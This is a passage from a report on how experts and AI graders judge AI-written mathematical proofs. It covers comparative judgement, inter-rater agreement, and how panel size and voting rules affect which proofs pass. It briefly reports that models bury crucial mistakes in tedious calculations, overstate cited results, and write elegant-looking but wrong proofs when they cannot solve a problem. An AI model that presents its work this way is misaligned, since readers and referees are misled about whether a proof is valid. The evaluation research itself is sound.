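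Even within education, the method has critics. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) objects that its use in high-stakes tests has spread despite relatively little research. In reply, *The validity of comparative judgement* (Jones and Inglis, 2023) summarizes a decade of findings on its reliability and validity.

### Nine proofs of one proposition

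In a study closer to the grading of AI proofs, mathematicians compared complete proofs of the same result. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, took nine arguments from a book of variations on the proposition that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x = 1 or x = 4. Thirty-eight mathematicians at two universities each judged 20 pairs of arguments, picking the one that better explained why the proposition holds. The table gives the arguments’ Bradley–Terry scores on the logarithmic scale.

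| Argument | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Factorises the equation, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that other values of x fail | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Factorises the equation, with a reason beside each step | −0.18 |
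| Taylor series | Expands the function as a series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Finds approximate solutions by computer | −2.70 |

The split-half reliability was 0.947, and the scores from the two universities correlated at 0.909. An earlier study, in which 112 mathematicians rated one proof against a list of adjectives, had found no such agreement. Mejía Ramos and colleagues think the difference is mainly due to the method. That is plausible, but some of these choices were also easy, since one of the nine arguments only finds solutions "very near if not equal to" 1 and 4.

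The elementary and two-column versions contain the same mathematical argument, but the elementary version scored 1.70 higher, which means it should win 85% of direct comparisons. The researchers suspect that experts found the extra detail in the two-column version excessive. Presentation made a large difference even though the instructions told the mathematicians to ignore how a particular audience might receive a proof.

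### Reviewers' choices in a library of formal proofs

Researchers can study preferences between proofs in a formal language without worrying about correctness, because a program has already checked every step. Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean, also has human reviewers, who often send a correct proof back for improvement. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) used these revisions to test AI graders. The test contains 218 pairs, each with the first version of a contribution and the version that Mathlib accepted. A grader succeeds on a pair if it gives the accepted version a higher score.

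In one pair, the first version re-proved a result that was already in Mathlib, and the accepted version replaced the whole argument with one line that used the existing result. The AI graders could search Mathlib, and all six marked the first version down.

Over all the pairs, the weakest grader, deepseek-v4-flash, matched the reviewers' preference 63.5% of the time and the strongest, claude-sonnet-5, 80.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing. But rerunning the same grader changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts, so a single run is a poor guide to which version of a particular proof is better.

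The AI graders saw and scored each version separately on five qualities, such as clear structure and good use of the library, and the software compared the weighted totals. ProofJudge therefore doesn't test whether AI graders do better when they compare proofs directly. The reviewers asked for changes to one proof and accepted the result, rather than choosing between two finished proofs. Their acceptance usually, but not always, means that they thought every change was an improvement.

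The best result may also be somewhat inflated. Caldwell used claude-sonnet-5 to select pairs with significant differences, which could favour differences that the model notices. The accepted versions are in a public library, so some may have been in the graders' training data.

### Mathematicians choosing between AI proofs

Few studies have asked mathematicians to choose between AI-written proofs of research problems. Abouzaid and colleagues asked the Second Batch referees for a verdict on each submission, so any remarks about which one was best were incidental. The clearest example of a direct comparison is in the first version of the RMA paper, where Zhao and colleagues showed members of their panel two proofs of the same First Proof problem at a time, again blind and in random order, and asked which was better overall. They also asked three AI models to choose.

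| System | Win rate, mathematicians | Win rate, AI graders | Problems unanimously judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2R | 0.45 | 0.48 | 3 |
| Agentic Researcher | 0.35 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 |

The choices rank the systems in the same order as the panel's verdicts, so they seem to have added little. GPT-5.2R and Agentic Researcher each have three correct proofs, and the choices rank GPT-5.2R higher. The verdicts give the same result, because GPT-5.2R has three incorrect proofs and Agentic Researcher has five.

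The win rates are hard to interpret. If every comparison had a winner and every system took part equally often, the six rates would average 0.5. The mathematicians' rates average 0.30, which would require ties in about 39% of comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled ties. The paper's tests of RMA's design have the same problem. Five revision rounds did best but won only 32% of their comparisons, although without ties the best option would win at least half. The AI graders' rate is also exactly 0.03 higher than the mathematicians' for all six systems, which is odd because separate judgments would normally differ by varying amounts.

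A system's win rate also depends on its opponents. Three of RMA's five opponents had no proof that the panel unanimously accepted, and the comparison left out Aletheia, probably RMA's strongest competitor. The Bradley–Terry model can correct for weak opponents, but it needs the results for each pair of systems, and the published table gives only totals.

### Two versions of RMA on the same problems

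Zhao and colleagues later ran a different kind of paired experiment. They drew 30 problems at random from 1,169 solved questions in a collection taken from research papers. They ran the full RMA system and a control version on each problem, spending at most $100 per run. The control was designed to test the value of RMA's stored record of its work. Mathematicians graded the proofs blind, as pass or fail. The full system passed on 25 problems and the control on 16.

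| | Control passed | Control failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Full system passed** | 12 | 13 |
| **Full system failed** | 4 | 1 |

*McNemar's test* asks whether a difference like this could easily be chance. It ignores the 13 problems on which the versions got the same grade, because those favour neither. That leaves 17 problems that only one version solved. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of one particular version winning at least 13 of the 17 is

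(2380 + 680 + 136 + 17 + 1) / 2¹⁷ = 3214 / 131,072 ≈ 0.0245.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to choose which 13, 14, 15, 16 or 17 problems that version wins. The exact p-value is twice this probability, or 0.049, because either version could have come out ahead.

The p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but one referee's change of mind could have raised it well above that. If the control had won one of the 13 problems that went to the full system, the split would have been 12 to 5 and the p-value 0.14. The result is moderate evidence that the full system is better.

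The experiment compares verdicts in pairs, and nobody had to say which proof they preferred. On the 12 problems that both versions solved, the referees might have found one proof much clearer or more original, but McNemar's test would count those problems as ties. An expert's preference would be most useful on these problems, because both proofs received the same verdict.

### Preferring a wrong proof

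Preferences are less useful when neither proof is correct. The RMA panel rejected all ten of Gemini Deep Research's proofs, yet they still won 7% of their comparisons. A referee who has to choose between two failed proofs may reasonably prefer the one with the better idea, but that win counts as much as a win by a correct proof.

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) use AI graders to compare solutions to 382 contest problems for qualities such as conciseness and simplicity. Their benchmark, ProofRank, compares two systems' proofs only when both are correct. They found that models often write elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they can't solve a problem, and counting these would improve the scores of weaker models. One drawback is that a weak model is then compared mainly on easier problems.

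Style can sway a referee's choice between two correct proofs, even when the systems' names are removed. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI-written proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements* with those in Heath's edition and finds a distinct AI style, so a referee comparing a human proof with an AI proof might guess which is which. A referee might also be able to tell two AI systems apart, because Petrov and colleagues found that models largely keep their own habits even when asked to write differently.

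Referees could reduce the effect of style by first identifying where the two arguments differ. *ProofDiff* (2026) describes software that splits two proofs into steps and proposes which steps correspond. Its developers have demonstrated it on only four pairs of proofs of standard results, such as the infinitude of primes, and nobody else has checked the 21 matches it proposed.

A ranking also doesn't show which proofs are good enough to accept. Multiplying every strength by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no particular strength can mean "correct". In the study of nine proofs, the scores range from 1.52 to −2.70, with no cutoff between valid and invalid proofs. Organisers could add a proof that experts have judged barely acceptable and see which submissions beat it, but a well-written false proof might beat it too. Exam authorities have similarly used comparisons to apply one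 test's standard to another. *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), a study from England's exam regulator, notes that the results are highly reliable but that little research has established how accurate they are.

It is safer to give verdicts first and compare only the proofs that pass, though this leaves far fewer comparisons. The Second Batch had 57 possible pairs of submissions to the same problem. Both submissions passed in only 16 pairs, and six of those were for problem 7, which all four systems solved.

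## How far expert graders agree

Verdicts, scores and rankings are of limited use if other referees would have judged the same proofs differently. Mathematicians mostly agree about proofs that are clearly right or clearly hopeless, but disagree more about those in between, where a referee has to decide how much an argument may leave out.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of proofs on which two referees give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high just because most proofs get the same verdict. For example, if two referees each pass 70 of the same 100 proofs, they would agree on 58 of them on average even if their verdicts were unrelated.

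| | Referee 2 passes | Referee 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Referee 1 passes** | 60 | 10 |
| **Referee 1 fails** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 60 + 20 = 80 proofs. But they would still agree 58% of the time if each passed 70% of the proofs at random, because both would pass a given proof with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

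κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, so the referees' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

The same raw agreement can give a much worse kappa. Suppose each referee passes 90 of 100 proofs and fails 10, but they never fail the same one. They still agree on 80 proofs. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is −0.11. The referees agree only on passes, though people most need them to identify wrong proofs.

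Judges in the Open Proof Corpus, a 2025 collection of contest proofs, agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them marked. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.81 if half of those proofs were correct and 0.70 if 80% were. Either figure is good, but contest proofs are much shorter than research proofs, and these used mathematics that every judge knew.

Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows whether the referees are right. Suppose every proof in a set has a well-hidden fatal gap, and each of two referees finds it 90% of the time, independently of the other. Both find it in 81% of the proofs and both miss it in 1%, so they agree on 82%. If each finds it only 10% of the time, they also agree on 82%, but nearly always on the wrong verdict. Kappa is 0 in both cases, because the referees' verdicts are independent and so match exactly as often as expected by chance.

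### Mathematicians reading the same short proof

In a mathematics education study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, although the material was far below their research level. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

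Mathematicians who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it. This makes sense, because a referee who rejects a proof can usually point to a particular step, while one who accepts it has only failed to find a fault. But most of those who had accepted the proof kept their verdict when the researchers showed them a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Apparently they had judged the problem unimportant rather than overlooked it.

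An earlier, smaller experiment had a similar result. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they checked short arguments. Even the mathematicians sometimes seemed to disagree about whether an argument was valid.

Despite these results, mathematicians may share a standard of proof. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but they considered both atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. They showed a strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods of inference. The single calculus argument may have been unusually divisive, however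 many people read it.

Most AI submissions to First Proof are typical written arguments, so on this evidence experts should usually agree about them. However, participants in these experiments knew all the mathematics in the argument and could read the whole of it closely. A referee may not know all the mathematics in a 12-page research proof or be able to read all of it closely.

Mathematicians also read differently when they referee. For their own research, they rarely read a colleague's paper from start to finish, and instead look for ideas they can use. They may trust a proof partly because other mathematicians have already read it. The referee of a new AI proof has no earlier readers to rely on and can't skip the dull parts, since any of them could contain an error.

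Graders' judgments also depend on who they think wrote the proof. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians and found that they checked an argument differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports a more direct test, in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments attributed to either mathematicians or undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. First Proof's referees knew that every submission came from an AI system. If that made them stricter or more lenient, it probably affected all of them in a similar way, so high agreement among them would not reveal it.

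Agreement about a proof's other qualities can be much lower. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked mathematicians to assess one proof for its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, and found widespread disagreement on all four. This is the survey of 112 mathematicians that Mejía Ramos and colleagues later contrasted with their own results on explanatory value. *As Thurston Says* gives more of the details. The proof came from a book of famously neat proofs, and the mathematicians rated how well each of twenty adjectives described it. Their answers fell into three groups:

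- The first group rated the proof high on aesthetics, precision and utility, and low on intricacy.
- The second rated it high only on utility.
- The third rated it low on everything, especially aesthetics.

Neither field nor career stage significantly predicted a mathematician's group, so an organiser couldn't use them to choose a panel with balanced tastes. Averaging the scores doesn't help much either, because a high score and a low one average to a middling score that neither referee gave.

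### The votes on First Batch proofs

The first version of the RMA paper, by Zhao and colleagues, contains the fullest public record of individual votes on research proofs by AI systems. It lists the votes on 66 submissions to the First Batch, including those from the open-source system Agentic Researcher. Between three and five referees read each submission, and they were unanimous on 57 (86%).

The referees disagreed in the other nine cases, but no submission got votes for both "correct" and "incorrect". Seven had votes for "correct" and "inconclusive", and the other two, both from Agentic Researcher, had votes for "inconclusive" and "incorrect".

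Cohen's kappa compares two referees. *Fleiss's kappa* extends it to larger panels by measuring how often two referees of the same submission agree and calculating chance agreement from the overall share of each verdict. Across all 66 submissions, pairs of referees agreed about 92% of the time. The votes were 33% "correct", 8% "inconclusive" and 59% "incorrect", so chance agreement is 47% and kappa is about 0.85.

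Part of that agreement comes from easy cases, such as the 20 proofs from the Deep Research products, which every referee rejected. The 26 submissions from RMA, Aletheia and OpenAI's internal model were harder to judge, and the panel was unanimous on 20 of them. On these 26, pairs of referees agreed 86% of the time, compared with 54% expected by chance, and kappa fell to about 0.7. Including more weak systems in a benchmark would raise measured agreement even if the referees were no more reliable.

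Google DeepMind's experts disagreed among themselves about Aletheia's proof of problem 8, and so did the RMA panel. When a second panel also splits, the proof is probably a borderline case, and a third panel is likely to split too. If the new referees agree with one another, the first split is more likely to have come from one person's mistake.

### Splits in the Second Batch

The Second Batch editors' summaries give every referee's recommendation for 24 of the 39 submissions, and *Continual Graph Memory* lists the recommendations for four more, the submissions to problem 4. The referees were unanimous on 25 of these 28 submissions, even though they had four verdicts to choose from. They split on 1A, 4A and 8A.

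Two referees of the same submission agreed about 89% of the time, if 8A counts as an even split between major revisions and rejection. They would agree 40% of the time by chance, so kappa is about 0.82. For all 28 submissions, the referees agreed on whether the submission passed. Their verdicts differed on 1A, but both verdicts were passing ones, and on 4A and 8A they split between two failing verdicts.

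Nine of the other 11 submissions passed, and their referees may well have split between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions". If the referees disagreed about the grade on all 11, the share of unanimous verdicts would fall from 89% to 64%. The summaries describe no dispute over whether any of the 11 should pass, so agreement on passing or failing was probably still very high.

These figures are hard to compare with those for people working alone, because Abouzaid and colleagues let the referees ask each other clarifying questions, and a good question can reveal an error. The referees of 8A also debated the verdict. These discussions probably made the grades more accurate, but the agreement partly reflects shared work.

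The split on 1A shows that referees can give different grades even when they agree that a proof is correct. One referee found the solution correct but recommended minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other gave the higher grade, essentially flawless, despite noticing that a description of the strategy in the middle of the proof was "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". This referee did not lower the grade because the description played no technical role.

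In other cases the referees agreed on a verdict for different reasons. Both referees who recorded a recommendation for 10A chose major revisions. One found the writing incomprehensible to all but a few experts, while the other pointed out that the proof was missing operator bimodules, which its central definition requires. All three referees chose major revisions for 10C, so the verdicts alone would count as perfect agreement. But one thought the proof was close to a rejection, and another chose major revisions specifically because the rest of the strategy was coherent.

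Agreement within each panel also does not show that the panels used the same standard. Submissions 8A and 10C each had a promising strategy but relied on a central claim that its citations did not support. Referees thought that someone could probably complete either argument, but only with substantial work. Yet the editors rejected 8A and asked for major revisions to 10C. There may be good mathematical reasons for the difference, but no referee graded both submissions, so the recommendations cannot show whether one panel was stricter.

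### A second panel for the Second Batch

Zhao and colleagues also had mathematicians grade the four Second Batch systems, alongside RMA's own proofs. Their panel's results differ from the official ones.

| System | Passes, official decision | Passes, RMA panel | Smallest possible number of changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 3 | 2 |
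| Momus | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both panels read the same 39 submissions, they disagreed on at least five, so they agreed on at most 34 (87%), with a kappa of at most 0.73. This is clearly lower than the agreement on pass or fail among the official referees of each submission. The panels may have disagreed on more than five, because opposite disagreements cancel out in the totals. For example, each panel passed one proof from Momus, but not necessarily the same one.

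The panels may not have read the same submissions. Zhao and colleagues never say that they regraded the published proofs, though the costs they give for the four systems match those of the official runs, which suggests that they did. ProofCouncil officially had no submission for problem 6, so the seventh pass they give it must come from one of the three submissions that the editors failed, from a new run, or from credit for the missing proof. If it comes from problem 6, at least four verdicts on the official submissions changed.

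The panels also had somewhat different instructions. Both counted minor revisions as a pass. The editors' test for a minor revision was whether the repair would need checking. Zhao and colleagues gave examples, a localised clarification or a corrected citation, which their referees may have read as a stricter limit. Zhao and colleagues also told the referees to judge clarity, so a correct but badly written proof such as 7B, which passed officially, might reasonably have failed with them.

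How the votes were combined could matter even more. Zhao and colleagues don't say how they handled split votes for the Second Batch. If they required unanimity, as they did for the First Batch, one doubtful referee out of three could fail a proof that the official editors would have passed. This might explain the lower totals for UCLA and ChatGPT even if individual referees read the proofs the same way, but it would make ProofCouncil's higher total harder to explain.

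Even so, the two panels put the systems in the same order: ProofCouncil first, UCLA and ChatGPT tied for second, and Momus last. They disagreed about the size of ProofCouncil's lead, which was one problem according to the official decisions and four according to the RMA panel. Someone deciding whether ProofCouncil's software is worth its extra cost could reach opposite conclusions depending on which result they used. Finding out what caused the difference would require Zhao and colleagues to publish the individual votes and confirm which files their referees read.

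### Different standards and missed errors

Two referees may disagree because one missed something or because they saw the same flaw and judged it differently. Most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus were of the first kind, while the one over Aletheia's proof of problem 8 was about how much detail a finished proof needs. Pointing out a missed error can resolve the first kind of disagreement, but pointing out missing detail is unlikely to change the judgment of a referee who has already noticed it and doesn't mind.

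A second reading can help show whether a referee overlooked an error or considered it trivial. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) had four mathematicians score six undergraduate proofs out of 10. In a second interview, they evaluated three of the proofs again after reading marks on them. With four graders, the study was too small to estimate how often mathematicians disagree, but its design would suit a panel for AI proofs. A referee who had overlooked an error could correct the score, while one who had considered it trivial would probably keep the same score.

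The same type of flaw can also deserve different verdicts, so a written standard can't remove all disagreement. Submission 2C cites a 1930 construction of a Möbius band as smooth, although the surface is smooth only to first order. The referees decided not to lower the verdict, because a 1977 paper contains the smooth version and the author would only need to change the citation. Submission 5C, which failed, also cites a result as stronger than it is, but there the stronger version was the main difficulty of the problem. A referee has to know the rest of the literature to tell these cases apart.

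Grading some questions is also partly a matter of taste. Problem 9 asks for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain coefficients, meaning a collection of objects that each coefficient counts. The three passing submissions use different collections. Referees called one of them slightly contrived and the other two slightly unnatural. Every referee who graded one of these submissions recommended minor revisions, though a strict referee could argue that an artificial enough collection hardly interprets anything. Experts can evidently agree on a verdict even when it isn't clear exactly what would count as an answer.

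### Narrow expertise and fluent writing

A referee who lacks the right background may accept a false step or fail to recognise a legitimate one. Submission 10D, for example, invents a definition of *proper proximality*, the property that systems had to prove. The paper it cites for this definition was published before anyone had defined the concept for the general class of algebras in question. A mathematician from a neighbouring field could check that the argument follows from the definition and never suspect that the definition is wrong.

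Even specialists differ in expertise. The two contributors of problem 1 took several days to find their example. One referee said that an expert who knew the work of Dan Turetsky and a few others well enough could solve the problem in hours. The referees of 1B and 1C knew this literature and objected strongly that the submissions did not cite it. Referees who had not read Turetsky would probably have found the same proofs more original and might have given them a higher verdict.

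How a panel handles gaps in expertise can affect its agreement figures. Zhao and colleagues let referees decline a problem outside their field, or answer "inconclusive" if they could not judge a specialised claim. Both options are better than guessing, but they affect agreement differently. When unsure referees decline, agreement rises because only the confident ones remain. If they vote "inconclusive", agreement falls, even when a specialist would find the proof clear.

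Fluent writing makes it harder to notice that a step is missing, because readers normally take a confident, technically detailed paragraph as a sign that its author understands the subject. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a published result as stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. The mathematician Daniel Litt told the magazine that students don't make errors on purpose, whereas "the models are not very honest". Mohammed Abouzaid described the errors as ones that nobody who knew the meaning of the words would make.

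The First Proof organisers found some First Batch solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Moskowitz. When a proof is that hard to check, two equally competent referees can easily reach different verdicts because only one happened to look up the citation or repeat the calculation that exposes an error. They can also agree because both missed the error.

### The problem's author and the human proof

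A referee who set the problem, as Richard Schwartz seems to have done for problem 2, has knowledge and expectations that the other referees lack. Schwartz had written beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his, but no such solution appeared. A referee with such clear expectations may be harder to impress than someone new to the argument. But people who know a proof well can also fill in a missing step from memory without noticing the gap.

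Contributors also suggested other referees to invite, and their quick opinions about the submissions helped the editors decide whether each needed two referees or three. Mathematicians tend to recommend colleagues whose work they know and respect, so a panel chosen this way may share more standards than one drawn from the field at random. This may be one reason the Second Batch referees agreed so often.

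Reading the human proof can also change what a referee considers missing. The referees of 3A, which passed, criticised it for not connecting the problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a statement about sums of numbers that the human proof relies on. With that connection, the system could have used a published theorem to settle all sufficiently small values of p. The criticism is fair, but a referee who hadn't read the human proof might never have thought of it.

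Schmitt and colleagues tested this influence on an AI grader, GPT-5.5 Pro, using submission 8A, one of ProofCouncil's failures. At first the model partly identified the weak step but recommended only minor revisions, which would have been a pass. After seeing the human proof, it identified the missing part as substantial and changed its recommendation to major revisions. Once it had also seen the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the submission had not proved its central claim. The test covered only one model and one proof, and the model may have followed whatever it read last. A similar test with mathematicians would give the human proof to only half of a panel. Comparing the two halves would help show how well verdicts on solved problems carry over to open ones, for which referees have no human proof to consult.

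## How many reviewers a proof needs

A second referee can catch an error that the first missed, provided they don't both miss the same things. The outcome also depends on the rule for combining their verdicts, because a proof can pass under one rule and fail under another with the same reports.

### Panel sizes in use

| Project | Referees per submission | Rule for the result |
|---|---|---|
| IMProofBench | 1, the problem's author | That grader's score |
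| First Proof, Second Batch | 2 or 3 | Editors read the reports and decide |
| First Proof, Third Batch | 2 or 3 | Pass if the average score is at least 0.5 |
| RMA panel, First Batch problems | At least 3 | Unanimity, otherwise inconclusive |
| QEDBench | 2 where possible | A third expert settles disagreements |

The figure for the Third Batch comes from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. *QEDBench* assigned two experts only "whenever possible", even though it covers university-level problems, for which reviewers are easier to find than for research problems. Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to confirm three referees for each problem in the Second Batch. These numbers probably depend as much on how many experts each project could find as on any estimate of how many it needed.

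### What each rule accepts

Suppose each referee misses the error in 20% of fatally flawed proofs and wrongly fails 10% of valid ones, and that referees make their mistakes independently. If three referees must all pass a proof, the chance of accepting a flawed one is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the chance of accepting a valid one is 0.9³, or 72.9%.

A majority of three accepts a flawed proof if at least two referees miss the error:

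0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 10.4%.

The same calculation for valid proofs gives 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

The last two columns of the table show what would happen on average to 100 submissions of which 40 are valid.

| Rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted | Passes out of 100 | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 20% | 90% | 48 | 25% |
| Two, both must pass it | 4% | 81% | 35 | 7% |
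| Three, majority | 10.4% | 97.2% | 45 | 14% |
| Three, all must pass it | 0.8% | 72.9% | 30 | 2% |
| Five, majority | 5.8% | 99.1% | 43 | 8% |

Adding a second referee and requiring both to agree cuts wrong acceptances from 20% to 4%, but it also rejects another 9% of the valid proofs. A mathematician who wants to build on a theorem would probably accept those extra rejections. Someone estimating how often a system succeeds might prefer a majority of three, which would pass 45 proofs when 40 are valid, while requiring all three to agree would pass 30.

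Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority can therefore change a benchmark's headline result. If four of ten submissions are valid, the same three referees would pass an average of 4.5 by majority and 3.0 by unanimity. In the Second Batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received five passes in the official decisions and three from the RMA panel. A difference in rules alone could produce a gap of about that size.

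For the First Batch, Zhao and colleagues required unanimity for both "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. If three referees with the error rates above used only those two verdicts, a valid proof would be graded correct 72.9% of the time, incorrect 0.1% and inconclusive 27%. A flawed proof would be graded correct 0.8% of the time, incorrect 51.2% and inconclusive 48%. Requiring unanimity therefore makes wrong verdicts rare but leaves many proofs undecided.

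Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as a panel grows. Five referees would all pass a valid proof only 59% of the time, so a proof with five referees faces a stricter test than one with three. Zhao and colleagues assigned at least three experts to each problem. If some problems had more, the verdicts on different problems are not quite comparable.

Under the Third Batch's rule, one referee who is certain that a proof is wrong can veto it, as under a rule requiring unanimity. If two referees score a proof 1 and the third scores it −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof fails. If the third scores it 0, the average is 0.67 and the proof passes.

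All these figures depend on the assumed error rates, which nobody has measured for research proofs. The judges in the Open Proof Corpus seem to have erred on about 5% of contest proofs. At that rate, a majority vote of three reviewers would accept 0.7% of flawed proofs, and a single referee might be enough for many purposes.

### Errors that every referee misses

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that referees miss errors independently. Suppose that 10% of flawed proofs contain an error that none of the available referees would notice, perhaps because it depends on a paper that none of them has read. Any panel drawn from these referees would then accept at least 10% of flawed proofs, whether it had three members or thirty.

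To compare this fairly with the earlier case, keep each referee's overall miss rate at 20%. Each then misses all of the hidden errors and one ninth of the others, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. If every referee has to pass a proof, the share of flawed proofs accepted is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ᵏ

for k referees. That is 20% for one referee, 11.1% for two and 10.1% for three. The third referee reduces wrong acceptances by only one percentage point, while the share of valid proofs accepted still falls from 81% to 73%.

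Suppose one specialist knows the missing paper and so misses only one ninth of errors, including one ninth of those hidden from the other referees. Alone, the specialist accepts 11.1% of flawed proofs, the same as two ordinary referees who must both accept. The specialist also accepts 90% of valid proofs, compared with their 81%. If all three members of a panel must accept a proof, replacing one ordinary referee with this specialist reduces the share of flawed proofs accepted from 10.1% to 1.2%.

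Under majority voting, the panel accepts 13.1% of flawed proofs with or without the specialist, because the other two referees pass every proof with a hidden error and outvote the specialist. This is a good reason to have editors read the reports, as First Proof did in the Second Batch. An editor can act on one referee's convincing objection even when the other two recommend a pass.

Real proofs contain errors of this kind. The three specialists who read submission 5C caught its misquoted theorem, but several mathematicians from neighbouring fields could have missed it.

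Referees can also miss the same gap because the organisers gave them the same marking scheme. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the schemes, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and human experts then revised them repeatedly to match their own standards. If a scheme still omitted an essential step, both graders might fail to notice that a proof lacked it. The instruction to give full credit for any complete proof protects valid solutions that take another route, but it doesn't help graders notice a missing step that the scheme also omits.

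If two systems make the same mistake and the same referees miss it in both proofs, both systems gain a pass. At least some referees read more than one submission to the same problem, since one referee, reporting on submission 1B, quotes their own review of "another, similar, AI solution".

### Separate reading and discussion

Referees who know each other's opinions may stop checking for themselves. In the earlier example, two independent referees each miss 20% of fatal errors and must both pass a proof, so they accept 4% of flawed proofs. If the second referee copies the first one's verdict half the time, they accept 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%.

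First Proof tried to prevent this by limiting discussion at the Harvard meeting to clarifying questions. A referee who did not recognise a formula could ask someone across the room instead of failing the proof or guessing. But the referees of 8A debated its verdict, which went well beyond clarification.

Such a debate can be valuable once everyone has read the proof separately. If three independent referees with the original error rates discuss every objection before deciding, and a correct objection always convinces the others, a flawed proof passes only when all three miss the error, which happens 0.8% of the time. At least one referee will wrongly object to a valid proof 27.1% of the time. If discussion clears up the objections in four fifths of those cases, the panel accepts about 95% of valid proofs. It then does nearly as well as majority voting on valid proofs and as well as unanimity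 on flawed ones.

A confident colleague could talk a referee out of a correct objection during discussion. If that happened with one in ten of the flawed proofs that drew an objection, wrong acceptances would rise from 0.8% to 10.7% of flawed proofs, slightly above the rate for a majority vote without discussion. Organisers could guard against this by collecting each referee's written verdict before the discussion and publishing it alongside the final one. Readers could then see how often referees changed their minds, and in which direction.

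### Averaging scores

For numerical scores, the *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts how reliability improves when several graders' scores are averaged. If one grader's scores have reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If one grader has a reliability of 0.5, two graders together have a reliability of 0.67, and three have (3 × 0.5)/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. Reaching 0.8 takes four graders and reaching 0.9 takes nine, so each extra grader adds less than the one before.

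The formula assumes that each score is the proof's real quality plus an independent random error. At a reliability of 0.5, quality and error contribute equally to the variance in scores. Averaging three scores divides the error variance by three, so quality then accounts for 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%, of the variance in the averages.

This again assumes that graders' errors are independent. Suppose that quality contributes 1 unit of variance to the scores, a liking for fluent writing that all the graders share contributes 0.5, and individual errors contribute 1.5. Two graders' scores correlate at (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, so the formula still predicts a reliability of 0.75 for three graders. But averaging three scores reduces only the variance from individual errors, from 1.5 to 0.5, so quality accounts for 1 unit out of 2, or half the variation in the averages. With a very large number of graders, the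 averages would be almost perfectly repeatable, but quality would account for at most two thirds of their variation because the shared liking for fluent writing would remain.

The Third Batch averaged scores from two or three referees. If a single referee's reliability were 0.5, the average of two scores would have a reliability of 0.67, and the average of three would have 0.75. That difference matters little for a proof that every referee scores near 1 or −1, but it could decide whether a proof with an average near the passing mark of 0.5 passes.

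### More referees or more problems

Extra referees make each proof's grade more certain, but they do very little to reduce the uncertainty in a system's overall pass rate, because that uncertainty comes mostly from which problems the organisers happened to choose.

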